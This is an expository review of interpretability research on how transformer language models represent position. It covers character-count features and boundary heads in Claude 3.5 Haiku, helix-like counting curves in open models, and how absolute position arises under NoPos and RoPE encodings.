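In SAEs with 131,000 features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty removed most dense features and made reconstruction slightly worse. The remaining features tended to be easier to interpret when Smith and colleagues gave more weight to more frequent ones. But the researchers were unsure whether the change was an improvement, since dense features might represent meaningful directions not yet understood. The penalty might also just split a dense feature into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret.

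A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their report that describes the penalty, also objected that splitting a truly dense signal could improve an SAE's interpretability scores while moving it further from the model's own features. The reply called this plausible and described the penalty as a proof of concept. Sun, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on such penalties, and they call for methods that can represent dense signals.

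If position varies along a single line, an SAE cannot replace a context tracker with several features for successive ranges, because each feature's encoder can only detect whether the signal is above a threshold. The SAE would have to combine position with something in the text, for example with one feature for late nouns and another for late verbs, or leave part of the signal out of its reconstruction, and neither result would look like a clean position feature.

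McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used a version of the penalty to train the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2*, a major public collection for the Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind reported in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it "prevented the formation of high-frequency features". A search for position features that began with dense features, as the one in Gemma 2 did, would therefore have almost no candidates to test in these SAEs. Finding no position features this way would not show that Gemma 3 lacks a position signal. Position-mean vectors would avoid the problem because they do not depend on SAE training.

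## How do features track position within a line of text?

The trackers in Gemma 2 2B count the tokens since a boundary. In text wrapped at a fixed width, a model instead needs to count the characters since the last newline to tell whether the next word will fit on the line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes this count and uses it to predict newlines. Their study includes interventions on the model, unlike the studies of position features in GPT-2 and Gemma 2.

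### A task that requires counting characters

Lines of fixed width are common in source code, email archives and court rulings. A model receives each token as an integer, which does not show how many characters the token contains. To predict a newline in the right place, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the maximum width, and the length of the word that would otherwise come next.

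In the study's main example, the last line of the prompt is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The intended limit is 50 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

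The prompt does not state the limit. Its first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. The study did not establish how well Haiku combines such clues from several lines.

To test newline prediction systematically, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues took a varied collection of prose, removed all the newlines and rewrapped the text at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability. Much smaller models can do this too, given enough text. Earlier work had identified newline prediction as a distinct skill in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

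### Ten features for 150 counts

The features come from a crosscoder with 10 million features. An SAE rebuilds the activations of one layer, whereas a crosscoder rebuilds those of several layers from one shared list of features, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains. If x_l is the activation at layer l, the general form is

f = σ(Σ_l W_enc,l · x_l + b_enc)

x̂_l = W_dec,l · f + b_dec,l

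A crosscoder can represent a direction that persists through ten layers as one feature, whereas ten separate SAEs would each have their own copy. Haiku's crosscoder is causal. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), causal crosscoders do not use later layers to rebuild earlier ones, which matches the order in which the model computes.

The researchers noticed the first count features on the aluminum prompt. Two features were active at the word "called", one for counts of roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other for roughly 45 to 65. To find others, they calculated each feature's average activation at every character count. For ten features in layers 1 and 2 (numbered from 0), this average varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each feature is active over one range of counts, and the ranges get wider further along the line. Neighbouring ranges overlap, so two features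 are active at most counts.

The tests from earlier sections would probably miss these features. A new line can begin at almost any token, so averaging a feature's activation at each absolute position would combine activations from different positions within a line. The rank correlation that Sun and colleagues used on Gemma 2 uses distance from the last newline, but it misses features that peak in the middle of a line.

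Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues compare the features with place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is at a particular location. On a straight track, each place cell fires along one stretch, much as each feature is active over one stretch of the line. The widening ranges also have a parallel in animals, which represent large numbers less precisely than small ones.

The comparison is about how the units respond, not whether a brain and a language model produce the responses in the same way. Wider ranges do not necessarily mean that the model counts less precisely. The features that Chughtai and Lau found at GPT-2's input also cover more positions after the first few, although GPT-2 looks up its positions in a table rather than estimating them.

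### A curve in six dimensions

A linear probe on Haiku's residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, so Haiku might store the count as a single number along a straight line. To check, the researchers averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors. These are like position-mean vectors, with character count in place of absolute position.

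It takes six principal components to account for 95 per cent of the variance in the vectors. If the vectors lay along a line, one component would account for nearly all of it. The vectors form a curve like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the other three. The linear probe still succeeds because it needs only one direction in which the count rises steadily. The curve also shows the same ringing as GPT-2's positional embeddings.

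The count is only approximate. The researchers also trained a classifier to choose between the 150 possible counts, and after layer 1 its root-mean-square error was about 5 characters. That is large for a word like "aluminum", which exceeds the limit by one character. The estimate improves with depth, since probes trained after each of the first four layers respond to progressively narrower ranges of counts.

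When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages stayed close to the original curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Ten features can represent 150 counts because two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them.

### How attention heads build the count

Haiku has no table that gives it the character count, so it has to compute the count, which it does mostly through attention. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that the outputs of attention heads affected the representation of the count four times as much as the outputs of the MLPs did, so they concentrated on the heads in layers 0 and 1.

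The heads start from the token embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. In principle, one head could do the counting. Suppose it gives every token since the last newline the same attention weight α and leaves the rest of its attention on the newline. If the newline contributes nothing and each other token contributes its length ℓ along a fixed direction, the head's output after j tokens is

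α · (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_j)

which is proportional to the number of characters in the line. With α = 0.02, this works for up to 50 tokens, after which the head has no attention left to give. But it produces a straight line in the residual stream, and Haiku's counts lie on a curve.

Haiku uses several heads, each of which makes a rougher estimate. Head 1 in layer 0, for example, attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line. The line must still be short at this point, and the head's output supports counts of 5 to 20 characters and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. The head then spreads its attention over recent tokens. By about the eighth token, it no longer attends to the newline at all, and its output defaults to about 40 characters. The head lowers this figure if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

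Other heads shift their attention away from the newline at different points in the line. The output of each head in layer 0 varies almost along a single direction, which differs between heads. As one head after another changes its output, their sum changes direction, which produces the curve. Five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 repeat the calculation with layer 0's estimate as an additional input, and 11 heads from the two layers reach 0.97.

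### Finding the end of the line

Haiku also counts the characters between one newline and the next and represents this line width at the newline token. Attention heads that Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues call boundary heads then compare the current character count with the line width.

The curve makes this comparison possible. In the simplest case, the counts lie on a circle, with the vector p(i) for a count of i, and the widths lie on the same circle. If a head's weights rotate the count forward by an offset ε, the attention score for a line of width k is

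p(i + ε) · p(k) = cos(2π(k − i − ε)/P)

where P is the number of characters in a full turn. The score peaks when the line is ε characters short of its limit, whatever the limit is. With an offset of 8 (a value invented for illustration), the head would attend most strongly to the newline at 42 characters if the width is 50 and at 72 characters if it is 80. If Haiku stored both numbers along a single direction, the score would be proportional to i · k. It would rise steadily along the line and have no peak near the end.

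RoPE uses the same mathematics to make attention depend on the distance between tokens. In a boundary head, however, the rotation is part of the learned weights and applies to quantities the model has computed from the text.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found this pattern in the weights. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key weights transform them, their similarity peaks close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no pattern.

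A single boundary head can't always distinguish how many characters remain in the line. One head, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Haiku has sets of about three such heads with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes all the values in the relevant range. The features that these heads activate resemble boundary cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall.

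These boundary features appear about a third of the way through the model and do not depend on the next word. Later features combine the remaining space with the word's length. On the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature activates when the next word would exceed the limit. Its two largest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum", and its output makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other features instead suppress the newline when the next word only just fits.

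Near the end of the model, at about 90 per cent of its depth, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions. The word fits if

characters remaining − word length ≥ 0

and because the two quantities do not interfere with each other, a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that do not. On real text, such a boundary had an AUC of 0.91: given one place where a newline was correct and one where it was not, it ranked them correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors arise because Haiku cannot always predict the next word. The researchers also expect that words of several tokens involve further steps they have not found.

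### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether Haiku relies on the curve, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues first removed the main directions of the 150 average vectors from one early layer. As a baseline, they removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing the main directions had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a newline.

They then replaced the count with a different one. If μ_i is the average activation at count i, the new activation for a token with count i is

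a_new = a − μ_i + μ_c

where c is the count the researchers chose. They made this change in three adjacent early layers, at the last two tokens of the aluminum prompt, and kept the two tokens' counts six characters apart. Varying c changed whether Haiku predicted a newline, and it was enough to change the activation within the six-dimensional subspace. A similar replacement of the number of characters remaining, in only two dimensions, also controlled the prediction.

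The replacement is more informative than the removal, because removal could damage anything else that shares the same directions. Replacement gives Haiku a plausible activation for a line of a different length, and the prediction changes accordingly. However, the published replacement experiments use a single prompt. Both experiments show that Haiku uses the information these features describe, but neither altered the ten features one by one, so they don't show whether the individual features are units of the model's own computation.

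In another test, the researchers changed only the text, inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length. This marker appears in listings of code changes, where a line count might need to start somewhere other than the newline. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@". They attended to the inserted marker, and the newline prediction failed.

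The researchers tried 180 two-character insertions. Most moderately reduced the probability of a newline, originally 0.79, but left it as the top prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly code symbols, and insertions that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to be more disruptive. This supports the researchers' account of the heads, because they had used that account to predict that "@@" would cause an error.

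### What the features and the curve each explain

The researchers probably would not have found the mechanism without the features. They had started with probes and interventions but made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. From the features, they learned that the character count and the line width are separate variables, and that Haiku keeps the width at the newline. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines when the researchers read the texts that activated them, and only tests on the rewrapped prose showed what each one responds to.

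A list of features is less useful than the curve for explaining what a boundary head does. If ten features represent the count and another ten the width, a full description of the head needs 100 numbers, one for each pair, while the curve reduces this to one rotation. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues call this a "complexity tax" because the features break one variable into many pieces, giving a description that is true but needlessly complicated. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained fragment curves in the same way.

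But researchers can plot the curve only if they already know which variable to average over. This is easy for a character count and much harder for a concept without a natural scale. For the parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as predicting the word "aluminum", the study used only features.

The division into ten ranges also seems not to be entirely arbitrary, since crosscoders of three sizes found features with very similar ranges. This is evidence against Michaud and colleagues' concern that larger dictionaries might divide a curve ever more finely. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the ranges develop from a fixed point at the start of the line.

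Some features did split in another way. Three cover about the same range, from about 20 to 45 characters, but one responds in lines of any width, one responds more strongly in wide lines, and one responds more strongly in lines close to their limit. Extra features may therefore combine the character count with the line width instead of covering narrower ranges.

Haiku has similar families of features for other layouts. Some track the row or column in a table. Others respond to the unused space at the end of a line. This helps to predict the first word of the next line, because a word short enough to fit in that space would have gone there.

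### The curve in other models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) look for the curve in models with public weights. They present examples from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B at layer 5, Pythia-410M at layer 6, and Gemma 2 9B at layer 11.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 8B more closely in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). A linear probe predicted the character count best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, lower than in Haiku. Three components accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variance among the average vectors, which formed a helix. Removing these three directions made the model break lines much further from the correct place, while removing three random directions had no effect.

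They also tried to improve the helix. They trained a small set of additional weights to bring the model's layer 5 activations closer to an ideal helix, but did not train them to predict newlines. The model's average error in where it broke lines fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell to 12.9 at best. Llama needs these directions to break lines well, but the cleaner helix accounts for little of the improvement, so the training must also have changed something outside the helix.

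A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, has heads similar to the boundary heads. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked it for sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. Three heads in layer 18 respond at different but overlapping stages of the sentence, and their total output is largest just before the end. The researchers then used prompts containing several random strings of the same length. The heads' keys for the target length and their queries for the current position lay on similar curves, and matched best where the position equalled the target. The mechanism therefore applies to words in a sentence and characters in a string as well as to line breaks.

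### Gemma 3 4B has a clear spiral only in later layers

The results from Gemma 3 4B differ more from those in Haiku. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths of 30 to 80 characters. They plotted the average response of each MLP neuron and each transcoder feature against the character count. They kept only the 32 strongest neuron activations at each token, so that neurons would be as selective as features.

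In the early layers, the averages for successive counts form roughly a straight line that is compressed at one end, which makes some counts hard to tell apart. A smooth spiral appears only at layers 18 to 22 of 34. The curve is already clear at layer 2 in Haiku and at layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Single neurons in these later layers have peaked responses like those of Haiku's features. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the eight transcoder features with the cleanest peaks at layer 20 and found that seven of them each follow the response of a single neuron. The weights also match in all but one of these seven pairs. These matches fit the paper's broader finding that many transcoder features closely copy neurons. For position within a line, these neurons are the closest known equivalent of OPT's positional neurons.

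The match is much less common outside this selection. With a looser definition of a peak, 142 features qualified across all layers, but only 27 of them (19 per cent) had weights that closely matched a neuron's. Most of the 27 are in layers 18 to 26.

Gemma depends on the count most strongly in layers 0 to 5, long before the spiral is visible. Interventions on the count subspace have a larger effect in these layers than in later ones, and removing neurons in the later layers reduces the accuracy of newline predictions only slightly. Perhaps attention heads have already compared the count with the line width by layer 18, so changing the count at that point has little effect.

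The early spiral may also be present but missing from the plots. The paper's text describes the plotted averages as residual stream vectors, but the caption calls them neuron activations. If the caption is correct, the residual stream could contain a curve in the early layers that the neurons there do not reflect. This is plausible because in Haiku, attention heads build the curve and the MLPs contribute much less. Plotting the averaged residual stream of Gemma's first six layers would show whether the curve is there.

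## Where does absolute position come from in models without positional embeddings?

NoPos and RoPE models, unlike GPT-2 and OPT, do not add position vectors to their input. Text-generating models of both kinds still develop some representation of absolute position, largely because of the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

### Models with no position encoding

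Language models that generate text perform only slightly worse without position encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of English text, for *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. Their largest model without position encoding reached a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for the same model with learned positional embeddings. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. ALiBi, an encoding that lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, did best, at 12.51.

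To find out whether the NoPos model represents position, Haviv and colleagues trained a small network on each layer's activations to predict a token's index, from 0 to 1,023. At the first layer, the predictions were no better than chance. Within four layers they were informative, and by the middle of the model they were about as accurate as predictions from the model with learned positional embeddings. The predictions became less precise further into the text.

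Haviv and colleagues also tested whether the model needs this information. When they shuffled all the tokens before a randomly chosen token in each text, the model's loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. The model evidently depends on word order, but this is weak evidence that it uses absolute position, since shuffling changes the order of the earlier tokens but not their number.

Voita and colleagues suggested that NoPos models encode position with positional neurons. Their NoPos model had many strong positional neurons, but none were oscillatory. It relied on broader patterns, such as neurons firing only before or only after a certain position. Oscillatory neurons appear late in training even in models with positional embeddings, so a NoPos model might also develop them if trained longer.

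Positional neurons depend on attention to first supply a signal that varies with position, because an MLP works on each token separately and cannot count the others.

### How a causal mask can reveal position

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask lets the model estimate how many tokens come before the current one. To test this, they trained an encoder, which has no causal mask, to fill in missing words. Its perplexity was 147 without a position encoding and about 4 with any of three encodings.

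A simple attention head could use the causal mask to encode absolute position. Suppose the head attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones, and that in some direction the BOS token has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0. The head's output in that direction is the average of these values. It is 1 at the BOS token, 1/2 at the next token, then 1/3, and in general 1/n at the nth token.

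A neuron that activates when this output exceeds 0.1 is active while fewer than ten tokens are available. With negative input weights and a suitable bias, a neuron is active only later in the text. Voita and colleagues found these single-boundary patterns in their NoPos model. An oscillatory neuron would need several such signals with different boundaries, because 1/n only decreases as n grows.

The example depends on one recognisable token at the start. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* that without such a token, equal attention gives the same average output at every position. If each token's value has mean μ over many texts, the average of any number of those values also has mean μ.

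The spread of the average still shrinks as the number of tokens grows. If the values are independent with standard deviation σ, the average of n of them has standard deviation σ/√n. An MLP can turn this change in spread into a change in the mean. If the values are normally distributed around zero, applying a ReLU to their average gives a mean output of about 0.4σ/√n, which is a quarter as large with 16 tokens as with one. One such signal would be very noisy in any single text, so a model would have to combine many.

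Dong and colleagues propose another route, which relies on real heads not attending equally to all tokens. Suppose a head attends more to tokens with a high value of some property, whatever the current token is. The more tokens it can attend to, the higher the largest value among them is likely to be. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the head attends only to the highest, its expected output over n tokens is n/(n + 1). They simulated a softer version of this head on 10,000 random sequences, with and without RoPE. The average output rose quickly over the first positions and then levelled off.

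The table compares the three signals, calculated for illustration.

| Tokens available | Average if only BOS has the value 1 | Spread of the average of ordinary tokens (σ = 1) | Expected highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.577 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.990 |
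| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

All three change rapidly over the first few tokens and very little later on. The BOS signal falls by 0.009 between the tenth and eleventh tokens, but by only 0.000001 between the thousandth and the next. This fits the finding that predictions of position from NoPos activations become less precise later in the text.

### From the first tokens to the rest

Dong and colleagues traced how position information spreads through a model. They continued the training of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, in several versions that included one with RoPE and one with no position encoding. They then calculated position-mean vectors from about 32,000 texts. After block 0, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct vectors, and those of all later tokens were nearly the same. After block 6, the vectors were spread out over all positions. (Dong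 and colleagues count these as layers 1 and 7.)

The clearest evidence comes from a model with no position encoding in which each token could attend only to the previous 512 tokens. After block 0, only the first few tokens had distinct position-mean vectors. The number of distinct vectors then grew by about 512 with each block. This matches the rate at which information from the start of the text can spread, which is one window per block.

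Dong and colleagues also removed parts of the values that attention heads retrieve from certain tokens. They then used cosine similarity to compare the position-mean vectors after token 256 with the original ones.

| Removed | NoPos: similarity | NoPos: perplexity | RoPE: similarity | RoPE: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 7.56 | 1.00 | 6.06 |
| Content of the first 4 tokens | 1.00 | 8.20 | 1.00 | 6.63 |
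| Position-dependent part of the first 4 tokens | −0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.17 | over 1,000 |
| Position-dependent part of tokens 4 to 256 | 0.90 | 10.23 | 0.99 | 6.11 |
| Entire value of the first 4 tokens | −0.16 | over 1,000 | 0.84 | 11.98 |

They conclude that the first tokens act as anchors from which later tokens derive their position. The results support this well for the NoPos model, but the last row is a problem for this explanation in the RoPE model. Removing everything that heads retrieve from the first four tokens left the later position vectors largely intact, and did far less damage than removing only the position-dependent part.

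A possible explanation is that heads direct much of their attention to the first token, whose value normally contributes little. Removing only the position-dependent part of that value leaves the first token with the value of an average token, which then dominates the output because the token receives so much attention. If so, the perplexity of over 1,000 reflects a broken model more than a loss of position information. Llama 3 8B behaved the same way, with perplexity rising from 6.7 to 16 without the first tokens' values, but to over 1,000 without only their position-dependent part.

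In a gentler intervention on the NoPos model, Dong and colleagues multiplied the attention scores between the first tokens and all others by 1.2. The position vectors then changed more slowly along the text, and the vector originally found at token 2,048 appeared about 2.4 times as far from the start.

The averaging example predicts a change in this direction. If a head gives BOS c times as much weight as any other token, its output with n tokens available is

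c / (c + n − 1)

which is what equal attention would give with only 1 + (n − 1)/c tokens. More attention to the start therefore makes every token seem closer to it. With c = 2, token 4,001 would produce the same signal as token 2,001 did before.

### Two sources of absolute position under RoPE

In a RoPE model, the score between a given query and key depends only on the distance between them, so absolute position must enter in some other way. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for its source in Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B, using 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each.

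For each attention head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of a query position i and a key position j, and fitted two regressions to the scores before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights. The first regression has a separate free parameter for every distance i − j, so it captures everything that distance can explain. The second adds i and j themselves. The measure is the improvement in fit:

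ΔR² = R²(distance, i and j) − R²(distance only)

A positive value means scores at the same distance drift upwards or downwards along the text. Averaged over heads, ΔR² was 0.014 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.015 in Qwen and 0.018 in Mistral, so absolute position explains less than 2 per cent of the variance in a head's scores on average. The highest value for a single head was 0.24, in Mistral. Llama 3.2 1B gave nearly the same average on random tokens as on real text, which suggests the drift doesn't come from the way articles are written. Because i and j enter the regression linearly, the measure would miss most of an oscillating pattern.

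Ruscio and colleagues identify two sources. The first is the denominator of the softmax. Suppose a head's scores depend only on distance, through some function f. The weight that the token at position i gives to the token at position j is then

a_ij = exp(f(i − j)) / Z_i, where Z_i = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i))

The numerator depends only on distance, but Z_i has one more term for each additional token. Suppose exp(f(d)) is 0.9 to the power d, so that the head favours nearby tokens. The weight that a token gives to itself is 1 at position 0, 0.53 at position 1 and 0.37 at position 2. It has fallen to 0.11 by position 24 and stays very close to 0.10 from position 50 onwards, since more distant tokens add almost nothing to the sum. (The numbers are invented.)

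The measured effect has a similar profile and is concentrated in the first 25 tokens:

| Query position | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

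Unusual keys at position 0 may be a simpler explanation for part of this concentration. The keys there are unusual, since heads attend to that position so strongly. Position 0 is the key in a third of all possible query-key pairs for the first five query positions, but in fewer than 1 in 200 for queries from position 200 onwards. Its unusual keys would therefore raise ΔR² mainly at the start, even if the denominator had no effect.

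The argument about the denominator also has a gap. It concerns attention weights after the softmax, but ΔR² measures scores before the softmax, which a head's own denominator cannot change. The denominator can affect scores only indirectly, by making a head's output depend on position. That output enters the residual stream, from which heads in later blocks compute their queries and keys.

Ruscio and colleagues nevertheless separate the contributions of the causal mask and the residual stream by removing the mask while the model runs. They attribute the part of ΔR² that disappears to the mask and the part that remains to the residual stream. The remaining share was 35 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B, 12 per cent in Mistral and 9 per cent in Qwen. But the share varies with how it is calculated. Mistral's rises from 12 per cent overall to 51 per cent for the first five positions and 66 per cent when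 averaged layer by layer. The models were also never trained without a mask, so removing it may have changed much else. The experiment is good evidence that the mask matters, but it cannot show how much each source contributes.

The second source starts at position 0. The token there can attend only to itself, so its activation at every layer depends only on which token it is. Llama and Mistral always place BOS at position 0, and Ruscio and colleagues confirmed that its activation was identical in all eight texts they compared. In the middle layers, its norm was about 14 times that of other tokens' activations.

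Later tokens can therefore use the BOS token as a fixed reference point. RoPE makes attention scores depend on the distance to it, which equals the later token's absolute position. For a query q at position m and the BOS key k at position 0, the score is q · R_(−m) k. If q and k are aligned in a pair of coordinates that rotates by 0.001 radians per token, the pair's contribution is proportional to cos(0.001m), which falls smoothly from 1 at the start to 0.54 at position 1,000. A head could use this to pass on a gradual signal of absolute position, although nobody has identified a head that does so.

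Ruscio and colleagues tested the role of the landmark in Llama 3.2 3B by replacing the BOS embedding with that of a random token. This lowered ΔR² at the first five positions from 0.115 to 0.068. However, they had also removed the causal mask, so position 0 could attend to the rest of the text and its representation could vary with that text. The result shows that the BOS embedding matters, but not how much position information normally comes from it.

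Attempts to trace the positional signal to a small part of the model failed. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the direction that best predicts position reduced the average ΔR² by 3 per cent, and removing the 52 heads that attend most to position 0 reduced it by 8 per cent. Removing 52 random heads reduced it more, by 17 per cent.

### Attention sinks and the BOS token

An attention sink is a token that attracts a large share of attention from all later tokens. BOS is usually the sink, but it is normally at position 0, so either the token itself or its position could be the cause.

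Ruscio and colleagues tested whether the attention sink depends on the BOS token or on the first position by moving BOS to position 8. The sink moved with it, and position 8 received an average of 92 per cent of later tokens' attention in the most affected head of Llama 3.2 1B, and 94 per cent in Mistral. When they replaced BOS with an uncommon word, position 0 received less than 5 per cent in Llama. The result for Mistral is unclear because they report only that position 0 received less than 40 per cent, which doesn't show whether its share fell from the 27 per cent it received with BOS in place.

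The attention sink can move with the BOS token because a head computes each token's key from that token's activation. The BOS embedding is the same at every position, so weights that respond to it can produce much the same key at position 8 as at position 0.

But position also plays some part. Qwen does not use a BOS token, yet one of its heads gave position 0 nearly all of its attention, whichever word was there. The first token is distinctive even without a special embedding because it is the only one that attends only to itself. In two layer 5 heads that attend mostly to position 0, the identity of the first token explained 91 and 86 per cent of the variance in the main component of the head's output. The signal from Qwen's attention sink therefore varies with the first word, whereas Llama's sink passes on the same BOS signal in every text.

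Dong and colleagues attributed attention sinks to position because attention to the first tokens dropped sharply when they removed the position-mean vectors from queries and keys. But if every text starts with BOS, the position-mean vector at position 0 is the activation of BOS, so removing it also removes the token's identity. Moving BOS to another position is the better test because it separates the effect of position from that of the token.

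Moving BOS could also show whether the sink is the origin for counting position. If the model computes later tokens' positions relative to BOS, moving it eight places along should shift their position signal by eight. Ruscio and colleagues measured where the attention went but not whether the position signal shifted.

### Do RoPE models keep absolute position in their activations?

Several results suggest that models with relative encodings keep little information about absolute position. In the RoPE encoder of *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, probes never explained more than 32 per cent of the variance in absolute position, but in most layers they explained about 70 per cent of the variance in a token's position within its sentence or line. In another model from the same study, which stores position and meaning in separate dimensions,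 this local position came entirely from the dimensions for meaning. The encoder probably infers it from words and punctuation.

Relative encodings can also weaken a text generator's representation of absolute position. Haviv and colleagues found that their NoPos model's activations seemed to contain more information about absolute position than the ALiBi model's. Both models had a causal mask and could have counted tokens equally well. A model that already receives the distances between tokens may benefit less from counting tokens.

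Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, tested small six-layer language models on the artificial task of stating how far apart two marked words were. In a model with absolute positional embeddings, they subtracted the position vectors from the activations at each layer. This lowered accuracy more than subtracting random vectors of the same length did. In a model with both absolute embeddings and RoPE, the difference disappeared after the second layer (block 1). Gu and colleagues conclude that RoPE suppresses explicit position vectors in the activations.

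That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The task requires a distance, which RoPE supplies, so the model did not need absolute position. Subtracting the original vectors may also miss the position signal in later layers. If early blocks transform the signal, as they do in GPT-2, it could remain in other directions.

The context trackers in Gemma 2 2B, however, suggest that a model with RoPE and a causal mask can represent absolute position, because their projections rise or fall with distance from the start of the input. The position-mean vectors in the RoPE version of TinyLlama also suggest this, since they spread out over all positions within a few blocks. But these vectors are averages over thousands of texts, so they can differ between two positions even if the difference is too small to notice in any one text.

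These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on very different standards of precision. A Gemma feature counted as a tracker if its rank correlation with position was at least 0.4, which is only 16 per cent of the variance in ranks. The encoder's best layer has twice that, so an SAE trained on it might well contain features that qualify as trackers. Some of Gemma's trackers may be much stronger, since a correlation of 0.8, for example, would correspond to 64 per cent.

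Explaining even 32 per cent of the variance in position does little to locate a token, so a context tracker can exist and still be useless for finding the 300th token. For a random token in a 512-token text, guessing the middle gives a typical error of 148 tokens. A probe that explains 32 per cent of the variance reduces the error to 122 tokens, and one that explains 99 per cent, as with learned embeddings, reduces it to 15. Knowing only which half of the text the token is in would explain 75 per cent.

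Whether attention is causal or bidirectional probably matters too. A bidirectional encoder has no causal mask to infer position from, so the 32 per cent from a RoPE encoder may be lower than the figure for a RoPE text generator such as Gemma.

A causal mask does not provide precise positions, though. On Gu and colleagues' distance task, the NoPos model scored 3.5 per cent and the RoPE model 92.6 per cent. Either the mask's position signal was too coarse for comparing two places in a text, or the NoPos model failed to use it.

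The difference in precision is enough to reconcile the probes with the trackers, but the role of the causal mask still needs a direct test. One could train two RoPE models of the same size on the same text, one with a causal mask and one without, and apply the same probe for absolute position to both. Plotting the probe's error against position would also show whether information about absolute position is limited to the beginning of the text.

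### The comparison with image models

Mannes and colleagues found SAE features for rows and columns of the image grid in vision transformers with added position embeddings, and these features affected classification. They found no counterparts in vision transformers with RoPE.

Their search scored each feature by dividing its average activation in its most active row or column by its average activation over the whole grid. In the models with added embeddings, the selected features had average scores between 5.2 and 9.8. In the two RoPE models they searched, no feature scored above 3.4.

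This score favours narrow features. A feature whose activation rose evenly from zero in the top row to a maximum in the bottom row would score exactly 2, despite following position perfectly, so the search would have missed gradual features like Gemma's context trackers. The SAEs were also less reliable on RoPE. Mannes and colleagues measured spatial structure as the correlation between how similar two patches' activations are and how close the patches are in the image. Passing the activations through the SAE changed this correlation by up to 0.21 in one RoPE model, compared with less than 0.07 in two models with added embeddings.

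The comparison is not fully controlled either. Only one pair of models shares a training recipe, and both classify 84.6 per cent of images correctly. At the input to block 0, the correlation was 0.57 in the model with added embeddings and 0.03 in the RoPE model, where it later rose to 0.46, so the encoding affects where spatial structure first appears. But Mannes and colleagues did not train an SAE on the model with added embeddings from this pair, so the difference in features could partly come from differences in training.

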